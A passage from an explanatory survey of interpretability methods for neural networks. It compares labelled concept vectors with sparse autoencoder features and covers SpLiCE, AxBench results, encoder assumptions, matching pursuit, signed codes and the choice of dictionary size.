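The comparison of directions somewhat favours patterns by design, because the "true" direction is a difference between activations with and without the concept, and the pattern is a difference between the averages of those activations. Retraining with the vectors gives more persuasive evidence. Pahde and colleagues retrained each classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp direction, then measured how much of the evidence for its predictions still came from the timestamp. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54% with the best filter.

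The benefit depended on the network. In ResNet18, the share fell only from 30% to 28%. The pattern raised that network's accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best filter, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%.

Patterns can also include other concepts, which the formula cannot correct. If A = ZD holds, the difference between the two class means is a sum of all the atoms, weighted by how much each atom's average code differs between the two sets of examples. This sum points along the concept's own atom only if every other concept is equally strong, on average, in both sets. If most of the striped examples are zebras and the random pictures contain few animals, the pattern for "striped" will include some "animal". A filter may cancel part of that if the examples include some unstriped animals. The quality of a labelled concept vector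 therefore depends a good deal on the choice of negative examples.

### The two vectors of an SAE feature

A sparse autoencoder learns two vectors for each feature. The encoder's vector acts as a filter that measures the feature's strength in an activation. The decoder's vector acts as a pattern, because it is the atom that the feature adds to the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) represents features with the decoder's vectors because they act as patterns, citing Haufe and colleagues.

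With the codes Z held fixed, the dictionary D that minimises ‖A − ZD‖² is (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA, the least-squares regression of the activations A on the codes. Haufe and colleagues prove that this regression gives the same result as their formula for turning filters into patterns. A well-trained decoder therefore contains the patterns that correspond to its encoder's codes, apart from any limit on the length of the atoms.

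As Haufe and colleagues note, filters are proportional to patterns only if the data channels are uncorrelated with each other and the extracted factors are too. The neurons of a real layer are correlated, so a feature's encoder vector (a filter) and decoder vector (a pattern) will usually point in different directions. A fair comparison therefore compares a classifier's CAV with an encoder vector, and a difference of means with a decoder vector. Treating a large angle between a classifier's CAV and an SAE atom (a decoder vector) as evidence that they represent different concepts confuses filters with patterns.

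### A dictionary of words

You can also name every atom in advance and still have a real factorisation. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP by using its text encoder to turn words into atoms. The dictionary contains the vectors for 10,000 common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. The space has 512 dimensions, so the dictionary is overcomplete by a factor of almost thirty.

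SpLiCE only has to find the codes. Like SCoCCA, it computes them for each image with the Lasso, but it allows no negative coefficients. With a suitable penalty, 5 to 20 words get a non-zero coefficient. To narrow the modality gap, Bhalla and colleagues first subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that the fixed dictionary separates SpLiCE from methods that learn their atoms.

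SpLiCE's descriptions can be surprisingly apt, and nobody has to label pictures for the purpose. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, it returned "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". In CIFAR100, a collection of small labelled photographs, it returned "swimwear" and "bra" among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the images and found that at least 70 of 600 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

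The codes also allow fairly precise edits. Setting the coefficients for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognising glasses from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

SpLiCE gives up fidelity to the activations. Image classification was nearly as accurate from the rebuilt vectors as from the originals, and more accurate than with learned dictionaries of the same size. But the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than reconstructions from random dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP also stores non-semantic information, which words shouldn't capture. That may be so, but concepts that have no short name could explain the low fidelity equally well. Adding ImageNet's class names, such as "red-breasted merganser", to the dictionary considerably improved accuracy on ImageNet.

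The method also relies on CLIP combining concepts by addition, which it does only approximately. When Bhalla and colleagues placed two photographs in opposite corners of a blank image, the best weighted sum of the two separate vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the combined image's vector, so about 40% of that vector's squared length was left unexplained. The method is also harder to apply to a network that doesn't share its embedding space with a text encoder, because such a network has no ready-made word vectors.

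### Labelled vectors against SAE atoms in AxBench

For language models, the choice is usually between training a vector on labelled text and looking up a feature in an existing SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE features, and had a language model write texts containing each concept. They trained the labelled methods on 144 examples per concept, half of which lacked the concept.

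The detection test measured how well a detector identifies texts that contain the concept, and included misleading texts that use a related word in another sense. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the researchers added each vector to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the answer separate grades from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

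| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

SAEs do poorly in these results, but most of their shortfall in detection comes from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to pick the SAE feature that best separated the examples, the gap between SAEs and the difference of means shrank by about nine-tenths. A wrong description lowers only the SAE's score, because the labelled methods learn from texts written to match that description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor performance partly reflects the limits of automatic descriptions.

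The detection test was not very demanding either. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, about the same as the SAE feature chosen with labels.

The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE features. The difference between filters and patterns would explain this, since adding a filter also disturbs whatever it was cancelling. In line with that explanation, the difference of means, which is the same as the pattern-based CAV, steered more than twice as well as the probe. But it can't fully explain the results, because SAE atoms are patterns too, and choosing them with labels improved detection without improving steering. A feature can track a concept closely and still have little influence on what the model writes.

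Labelled vectors also had only a modest lead in steering. The difference of means beat the SAE feature in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and both did far worse than asking the model to mention the concept.

### Attempts to reverse the steering result

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal. They suspected that SAEs had lost because of poor labels, so they replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active in a post and how well this predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

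On several forums, features chosen this way steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in AxBench. When asked how to say "good evening" in French with its "alcohol" feature turned up, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking.

This shows that some SAE atoms steer much better than the AxBench averages suggest, but not that SAEs beat labelled vectors. The LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested simpler ones and kept only the best matches. Prompting also did better on the new concepts and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer the language model Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs. The result isn't really a success for unsupervised discovery either, because they used thousands of human-written tags to choose the features, and labels seem to help a dictionary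 about as much as they help a CAV.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a clearer advantage over a labelled vector. The task was to steer answers towards levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from remembering to creating, and answers were scored with AxBench's method. For the level "understand", optimising sparse features scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for a vector made by contrasting labelled examples. Optimising dense activations scored 0.907, so most of the improvement seems to come from the optimisation and the rest from the sparse features.

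### Probing with SAE codes

A dictionary might also help someone who already has labels. If its atoms match the concepts a model uses, a classifier trained on the codes should be more robust to misleading data and need fewer examples than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to judging whether a headline ran on the front page.

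For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with five ordinary classifiers, most of them trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations. To avoid choosing a method after seeing its test results, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on fresh test data. They counted the SAE as useful if adding it to the practitioner's options raised the test score.

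With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should have favoured interpretable features: as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, and up to half the labels flipped at random. The SAE gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. Flipped labels make the validation data unreliable, so for that condition the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

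It also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. The description "mentions of living rooms" was accurate for the English text, but it misleadingly suggested that the feature would detect the concept in French too.

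Kantamneni and colleagues failed to replicate the small advantage for SAE classifiers that an earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found. They offer weak baselines in the earlier study as one possible explanation. Their SAE classifiers, which used only the last token of each text, beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text, as the earlier study had done, raised the figure to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a comparable way to combine tokens, so much of the apparent benefit had come from using more of the text.

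Both methods use the same labels, and the SAE's codes are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information the activations lack. An SAE could only have helped by arranging that information more conveniently. Kantamneni and colleagues admit that even a perfect dictionary might bring only a slight advantage on such tasks.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the learned dictionary causes the trouble, and that linear probes have a separate problem. If a layer stores concepts in superposition, a probe can work on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones, because interference depends on which concepts occur together. They estimate that with a million concepts, 100 active at once, sparse decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. These figures ignore constant factors, but many language models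 have widths between the two.

Linear probes and SAEs both failed in simulations when trained on some pairs of concepts and tested on pairs that had never occurred together. Solving a separate sparse-coding problem for each input, as SpLiCE does, recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. The same method fell short of that with the SAE's dictionary, so replacing the encoder did not make up for poorly learned dictionary atoms.

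On real activations, sparse coding with a dictionary learned by a classical method beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to beat a probe on the raw activations. The Pythia result is an exception to the pattern of 2025, though so far it comes from a very small model.

### When to use labels and when to use discovery

If the concept is known and examples are easy to get, labels are the better choice. AxBench's synthetic texts cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost under one cent, and adding a concept later doesn't require retraining the others. A classifier's filter is the natural choice for a monitor that has to detect the concept. The difference of means is the natural choice for steering or for measuring the network's sensitivity to the concept, with negative examples that match the positive ones in other respects.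 A shortage of labels is a poor reason to switch to an SAE, given how it performed with very few examples.

Discovering concepts makes sense when nobody knows which ones to label. Ghorbani and colleagues' basketball jerseys are one example, and Kantamneni and colleagues found others in their own datasets. One SAE feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style. Another feature led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. When they compared labels with the majority vote of three language models, 25% differed.

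In both cases they later reached the same conclusion without the SAE, by looking at what an ordinary classifier responded to. This weakens the case for dictionaries when a labelled dataset already exists, but without one there is no classifier to inspect. Even with labels, an SAE is still useful in practice because its features come with descriptions, and it can split a classifier's evidence into several parts, while a single labelled vector gives only one direction.

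The two approaches also combine well, because researchers can use a dictionary to find concepts and then collect examples of them. Wu and colleagues did this with the descriptions of about 16,000 SAE features. They generated labelled texts for each description and released a dictionary of difference-of-means vectors trained on those texts.

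## Choosing the activations and the constraint

Before learning a dictionary, one has to choose which activations form the rows of A and which constraint to put on the codes and atoms. Papers usually discuss the constraint much more, but the rows of A already limit what an atom can represent.

### What a row of A stands for

ACE uses separate image segments, so K-means can group car wheels without the rest of the car affecting the result. But an isolated segment is an unusual input for a classifier trained on whole photographs, and Fel and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that segments could bias the explanations. ICE avoids this by keeping the image whole. It also keeps one row of activations per position, which shows where a concept appears. CRAFT loses that information because it averages the activations over each crop.

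Averaging also makes the codes less sparse. If the activation at every position is a weighted sum of atoms, the average is a weighted sum of the same atoms with averaged coefficients. In a crop that is half dog and half grass, each position uses only the dog atom or the grass atom, but the averaged row uses both, each at half strength. A limit on active atoms that works for single positions can therefore be too tight for crops.

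In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models and many recent vision models, a row is normally one token. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses 261 tokens per image from the vision model DINOv2. Most correspond to patches of the image, but a few have no location. An analyst who wants to locate a concept in the image might leave those out.

The rows can also come from a single class or from a whole dataset. For the class "lemon", Fel and colleagues found concepts such as the texture of the peel, the shape of a wedge, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. These concepts describe differences among lemon photographs, and they helped explain some errors, such as the classifier mistaking an orange for a lemon because the two fruits share a peel texture. A dictionary fitted to every class has to describe many other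 things too, and may have no atom for unripe lemons. Researchers usually train SAEs on such mixed data and compensate by using thousands of atoms.

### Centring, scaling and negative numbers

Most SAEs subtract a learned offset vector from each activation before encoding and add the offset back after decoding. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) initialize the offset at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Outliers affect this point less than they affect the mean. They also rescale every activation and atom to length one. In their experience, the error and consistency of SAEs depend heavily on such details.

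Rescaling all activations to the same length gives them equal weight in the fit. Otherwise, an activation twice as long as another contributes four times as much squared error for the same proportional reconstruction error, so long activations dominate the dictionary. However, rescaling also maps two concepts that differ only in how far they lie along one direction to the same point.

A poor offset can affect the dictionary's atoms. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on MNIST images of handwritten digits. All four standard types learned an atom that closely resembled the negative of the offset, and in two of them it was the most frequently active atom. Such an atom seems to cancel part of the offset rather than represent anything about the digits.

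One could also learn a more general transformation of the activations. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, borrow the idea from communications engineering, where a "matched filter" detects a known signal by taking its inner product with the incoming data. This filter is the best linear detector only if the noise is equally strong in every direction, so they train a linear map that reshapes the activations before passing them to the dictionary. They then use each atom both to detect its concept and to rebuild the activation. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, their method did better than existing SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but brought only marginal gains on the probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

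Noroozi and colleagues also tried removing directions that have little effect later in the network. They estimated how strongly, on average, a change in each direction affects the final layer, and kept the top 1,536 of 2,304 directions. Classifiers trained directly on these reduced activations did better on SAEBench than those trained on the originals. The reduction combined with the new SAE helped slightly, and only when the classifier could use very few atoms. The main risk is that a direction with a small average effect may still matter in some contexts.

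NMF restricts these choices a good deal because it requires non-negative data. An analyst using NMF can't centre the activations, since subtracting the mean creates negative values even in a layer that ends in a ReLU. A transformer's residual stream has both positive and negative entries even before centring. Setting the negative entries to zero would make NMF possible, but the analyst would then be explaining different activations from the ones the network uses.

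### Which layer to use

ACE, ICE and CRAFT generally use a deep layer, but Fel and colleagues note that none of the three methods came with a quantitative justification for this. They tested the choice on the image classifier ResNet-50 by applying PCA, K-means and NMF to the outputs of four successive blocks. The last block scored best overall on their measures of extraction quality. Estimates of each concept's importance to the output also became more faithful towards the end of the network. This is unsurprising because the class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer.

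The evidence on importance is more convincing than low reconstruction error in a late layer, because it concerns what the network does with the concepts. Classifiers tend to cluster images of the same class in their last layers so that a linear boundary can separate the classes, and a few atoms can easily reconstruct a tight cluster whether or not they mean anything. This clustering may also erase differences within a class that an earlier layer still represents.

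These results cover one convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They are a reasonable guide for similar classifiers, but not for language models, where the last layers prepare a prediction of the next token. Noroozi and colleagues, for example, worked on layers 12 and 20 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B.

### PCA, K-means and NMF on three classifiers

For the penultimate layers of ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2, Fel and colleagues also compared the three classical constraints. They averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has fewer than 1,500 training photographs per class, so most of the 16,000 images were presumably crops.

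| ResNet-50 | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of codes equal to zero | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability of the atoms | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between real and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from rebuilt to nearest real activation | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Lower is better in every row except the second. The paper describes that row as the share of non-zero codes, but the numbers must be shares of zeros, because K-means gives each activation exactly one atom.

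The order of the errors follows from the constraints, so the size of the gaps is more informative. Forbidding negative numbers raised the error by only 0.03, while allowing only one atom per activation raised it by 0.12.

PCA's codes contain no zeros because each entry is an inner product, which is zero only if the activation is exactly perpendicular to the atom. K-means uses one atom per activation, so its sparsity of 0.95 implies 20 atoms. If NMF also had 20, a typical activation used about 11 of them in ResNet-50, which is hardly sparse, and six or seven in the other two networks.

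K-means is stable because each atom averages many activations, so replacing some of them barely moves it. PCA ranks directions by the variance they capture. When two directions capture nearly the same amount, a small change in the data can rotate both within their shared plane, and later atoms must then shift to stay perpendicular. Some of PCA's instability may also be an artefact, since an atom and its negative are equally good solutions, but plain cosine similarity treats a flipped sign as a large change.

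The last two rows show a trade-off. K-means stays close to real data, but its 20 cluster centres represent the whole distribution only crudely. PCA reproduces the spread of the data better in ResNet-50, but it can return negative values for neurons that are never negative. In EfficientNetV2, NMF did well on both measures and matched the distribution best (0.38, against 0.46 for K-means and 0.47 for PCA). In ResNet-50, it only tied with K-means.

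PCA misses a concept that appears in every image, and none of these numbers shows this. Suppose we add a third neuron, for "dog's head", to the earlier example of wheels and windows, and its value is 5 in all three images. The activations are now (3, 0, 5), (0, 3, 5) and (3, 3, 5). PCA subtracts the mean, which makes the third entry zero in every image, so no principal component includes it. K-means keeps the head but puts it in every cluster centre, where nobody would recognise it as a separate concept. NMF with three atoms can give the head its own atom, along (0, 0, 1), but it can fit the activations just as well by using the three activation vectors as atoms.

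Adding pictures of other classes would let PCA detect the head, because the head would then be present in some rows of A and absent from others. Fel and colleagues similarly say that this property of PCA could be useful for studying all classes at once.

They concluded that NMF was the best compromise. On ResNet-50, K-means was sparser and more stable and did equally well on the distribution measures, so the best choice there depends on what one wants. NMF had lower error, though, and it can describe an image as a combination of concepts, which seems a good enough reason to prefer it for photographs.

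That finding dates from 2023 and covers only three convolutional classifiers, each examined one class at a time with a small dictionary. SAEs have since become the usual choice for transformers because the networks researchers now most want to explain have activations with negative entries and need dictionaries too large for the older algorithms, not because SAEs beat NMF in a comparable test. Most of the current debate is about which kind of SAE to use.

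### What each SAE encoder assumes

Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE encoder works well only for concepts arranged in a particular way. An encoder computes a score for each atom, v = aW + b, and then moves v to the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, this is the set of vectors without negative entries, so negative scores become zero. For TopK, it is the set of vectors with no negative entries and at most K positive ones. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which amounts to a ReLU combined with a yes-or-no decision for each atom.

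The permitted set determines an atom's receptive field, the region of activation space in which its code is positive. An atom can represent one concept cleanly only if this region contains the concept's activations and no others.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, the receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so using either encoder assumes that such a boundary can separate each concept from all the rest. If the activations of three concepts lie along the same direction, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, a flat boundary can separate the concept at either end from the other two, but not the one in the middle.

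With TopK, an atom also has to outscore most of the other atoms. Apart from the bias b, doubling an activation doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged, so receptive fields are roughly bundles of rays from the origin. TopK can therefore separate concepts that point in different directions, even when no flat boundary could separate them. But K is the same for every input, so TopK also assumes that all concepts need the same number of atoms.

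Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on progressively more realistic data. They began with clusters of points in two dimensions. Each cluster stood for a concept, and some were closer to the origin than others. For each atom they computed the F1 score, which combines how many of a concept's points the atom detects with how many of its detections are correct. ReLU and JumpReLU reached a perfect 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that it couldn't. An atom that detects all of a concept's points plus two other concepts of the same size would score 0.5. TopK was mediocre on both clusters.

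The second experiment used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions; the 6-dimensional cluster required a K of 8. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active atoms to the cluster, but with denser codes, the same atoms became active for several concepts.

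The pattern was similar in a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech. TopK needed a different K for each part of speech, while the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU peaked at different levels of sparsity. On DINOv2's activations for ten classes of photographs, the scores of ReLU and JumpReLU again varied a good deal between classes.

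Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to show that the assumptions can be changed. Each atom has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its score depends on the activation's distance from that point. The codes are non-negative and sum to 1, but any number of them can be positive. SpaDE had perfect F1 scores on both clusters in the first experiment and on four of the photograph classes, including tench and gas pumps.

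This success is weaker evidence for SpaDE as a general method than it seems, because every input in these experiments belonged to only one concept, which suits an encoder that looks for the nearest prototypes. SpaDE is close to a soft version of K-means, which had trouble with photographs that contain several things at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to mutually exclusive concepts, and also that SpaDE can split one concept among overly specialised atoms. Their negative results don't depend on SpaDE, however, and explain why an SAE with low average error can still miss particular concepts.

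Tests in which the true directions are known also suggest that the best encoder depends on the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions. JumpReLU and two other encoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the easier of two settings. In the harder one, every encoder found only the most frequent directions.

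The ranking was different in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which uses 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Some of its concepts tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true directions best, despite their poor reconstruction. Nested portions of their dictionary are each trained to rebuild the activation on their own, which pushes general concepts into the first atoms and presumably helps when the data are hierarchical. No encoder recovered everything, even though the data were constructed to follow the linear representation hypothesis.

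### Choosing atoms one at a time

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all score every atom against the same activation in a single step. If two atoms are similar, both get high scores even when only one of the concepts is present. Suppose a dictionary has the atoms

dog = (1, 0, 0), wolf = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and grass = (0, 0, 1),

and an image of a dog on grass has the activation (4, 0, 1). The inner products with the three atoms are 4, 3.2 and 1. An encoder that keeps the two largest returns dog and wolf, and misses the grass.

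Matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, chooses the atoms one after another:

1. Start with the whole activation (minus any offset) as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom and pick the atom with the largest one.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the inner product, from the residual.
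5. Return to step 2 until the allowed number of steps is used up.

In the example, the first step picks dog with a coefficient of 4 and leaves the residual (0, 0, 1). This residual's inner products with dog and wolf are zero, so the second step picks grass, which reduces the residual to zero. When the atoms have length one, each step reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the residual's inner product with the chosen atom, so an extra step can never increase the error. Here the squared length falls from 17 to 1 and then to 0.

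A trained TopK encoder could also solve this small example, because its detection weights don't have to equal the atoms. If the weights for "wolf" pointed along (0, 1, 0), the dog would no longer activate "wolf". But a dictionary with far more atoms than dimensions can't have a detector for every atom that responds to no other atom, so one-step encoders work reliably only when coherence is low.

Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into an SAE, which they called MP-SAE, and compared it with four one-step SAEs on MNIST. With the same number of active atoms, MP-SAE had the lowest error, even though it has only about half as many parameters because it has no separate encoder weights. It also kept improving as they added atoms to the dictionary, while the others levelled off. The atoms with the largest average coefficients looked like clean whole digits, and MP-SAE tended to pick them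 first. Later steps added pen strokes that corrected the shape.

At the same level of sparsity, MP-SAE also explained more of the variance in four large vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. The atoms in its dictionaries were more similar to one another than those in the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms it used together for one input were less similar. This is the desired result in the dog and wolf example, since the dictionary can contain both concepts and still keep them distinct.

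A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested whether the SAEs also learned the right atoms. Its artificial data had 20 concepts, including three general ones with three sub-concepts each. The ReLU and BatchTopK encoders (BatchTopK applies the limit K on average over many inputs) mixed sub-concepts with their general concept. Matryoshka separated the levels but distorted the relations between sub-concepts of the same parent. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure as long as the sub-concepts weren't too similar. On CLIP's vectors for images and captions, standard SAEs mostly learned atoms that responded only to images or only to captions, while many of MP-SAE's atoms responded to both.

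The number of steps can also be changed after training. On DINOv2, MP-SAE's error kept falling as it used more atoms per input. A TopK SAE could get worse with more atoms, because its dictionary had adapted to sums of exactly K atoms.

The main objection is that better reconstruction may come from fitting noise. In SynthSAEBench's much larger artificial dataset, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAEs lowered the error by exploiting interference between overlapping concepts, without learning the true directions. After the main concepts are subtracted, a residual remains, and a search through thousands of atoms will usually find one that matches it slightly. Noroozi and colleagues report that choosing atoms in sequence has improved reconstruction on language models but has not made the codes more useful for probing. Sequential selection is also slower, because each active atom requires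 another pass through the dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues got similar results with a different multi-step encoder. On artificial data, the encoder cut the error from 0.318 to 0.001, and separate training runs produced almost identical atoms. On the language model Pythia-160M, it again had the lowest error of the SAEs they trained, but its atoms varied more between runs than those of any other type. The artificial activations were exact sums of a few atoms, and real ones may not be. The evidence so far supports matching pursuit more for vision models with clearly hierarchical concepts than for language models.

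### Allowing negative codes

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK also force the codes to be non-negative, a restriction that has little to do with sparsity. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives all three from sparse coding, which minimises half the squared error plus a penalty on the codes. Taking one step from zero towards the minimum gives an encoder whose form depends on the penalty. For an atom with score u, the step sets the coefficient to the value of z that minimises ½(z − u)² plus the penalty.

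- A penalty of λz gives z = u − λ, or zero if that is negative. This is a ReLU, and it makes every coefficient too small by λ.
- A fixed penalty of λ for each active atom gives JumpReLU. Keeping the atom costs λ and dropping it costs ½u², so the encoder keeps u, at full size, when it exceeds √(2λ).
- A ban on more than K active atoms gives TopK, which also leaves the surviving coefficients at full size.

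In each case, Zhu and colleagues must add the condition z ≥ 0 to obtain the standard encoder. Without it, the limit of K active atoms gives AbsTopK instead, which keeps the K scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

They argue that many concepts have two opposite ends. With non-negative codes, a direction from "male" to "female" needs two opposite atoms, while AbsTopK can represent it with one. They show an atom with a positive code for "man" and a negative code for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

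In tests on four language models, AbsTopK mostly had lower error than TopK and JumpReLU. It also did better at steering. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with a TopK atom raised a safety score from 17.0 to 78.2, compared with 81.3 for AbsTopK and 80.6 for a difference of class means. AbsTopK also preserved slightly more of the model's general knowledge than TopK did. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means had a higher safety score than AbsTopK, so those two methods were about equal overall.

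Nelson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the lower error. When they used the same training recipe for both methods, AbsTopK's error was higher than TopK's on Pythia-160M (0.177 against 0.166) and on DINOv2 (0.235 against 0.217). They suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement. AbsTopK did produce more consistent dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, the matched atoms of two runs had an average similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for TopK.

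The two papers also report conflicting results on a test of whether removing atoms can rid a classifier of a misleading correlation. Zhu and colleagues report a marked improvement over TopK, but in Nelson and colleagues' version the score fell from 0.381 to 0.330. Nelson and colleagues point out that the test may favour TopK because it removes a concept by setting its code to zero. Zero means that the concept is absent in a non-negative code, but in a signed code it may mean the midpoint between "male" and "female" rather than an absence of information about gender.

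Opposite directions also may not always have opposite meanings. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, unrelated features ended up in opposite directions because they were rarely active together. TopK would give each feature in such a pair its own atom, while AbsTopK could merge them into one. An analyst who uses signed codes should therefore look at examples from both ends of an atom before naming it. If the ends are unrelated, merging them has reduced the number of atoms but made the explanation worse.

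*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) combines the two ideas by using matching pursuit to pick the atom whose inner product has the largest absolute value. This suits data in which concepts are both similar and two-sided, but the sign is still difficult to interpret.

In practice, the choice of constraint is a guess about how the network arranges its concepts, and each guess tends to go wrong in a recognisable way:

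| Constraint | Assumption about the data | Benefit | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row shows one concept | Stable atoms close to real activations | Rows with two objects lie far from every atom |
| PCA | Concepts are perpendicular and differ in variance | Lowest error for a given number of atoms | Atoms change when refitted; rebuilt ReLU activations turn negative |
| NMF | Activations are non-negative sums of parts | Combines concepts without cancelling them | A has negative entries; atoms look like whole objects |
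| ReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept | Number of active atoms adapts to the input | Atoms respond weakly to several concepts; coefficients are too small |
| JumpReLU | As for ReLU, with a minimum strength | Adapts to the input without shrinking coefficients | Atoms for weak concepts also respond to stronger ones |
| TopK | Concepts differ in direction and need equally many atoms | Direct control of sparsity | Error stays high for some concepts until K rises |
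| SpaDE | Concepts form clusters separated by distance | Handles clusters that no flat boundary can separate | One concept splits into many narrow atoms |
| Matching pursuit | Concepts can be explained one after another | Can tell similar atoms apart; K can change after training | Error falls but the codes predict known concepts no better |
| AbsTopK | Opposite directions have opposite meanings | One atom for a two-sided concept | The two ends of an atom are unrelated |

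## Choosing the number of atoms and how many may be active

After choosing a constraint, an analyst has to decide how many atoms the dictionary should have and how many each input may use. Reconstruction error can't determine the number of atoms, because adding atoms almost always lowers it. A larger dictionary can contain a smaller one and leave the extra atoms unused, so its lowest possible error is never higher than the smaller one's.

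Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of atoms each time, from 768 to 98,304. The error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall, even though the average number of active atoms hardly changed from the third size onwards.

This process can continue until the dictionary has an atom for every activation, when one active atom per input gives zero error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) finds that, under the original SAE objective, which penalises large codes, the best solution keeps dividing the data as the dictionary widens, until each direction that occurs in the data has its own atom. The dictionary is then closer to a list of inputs than a list of concepts, as with the "wheel and window" atom in the three-image example.

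### Splitting and absorption

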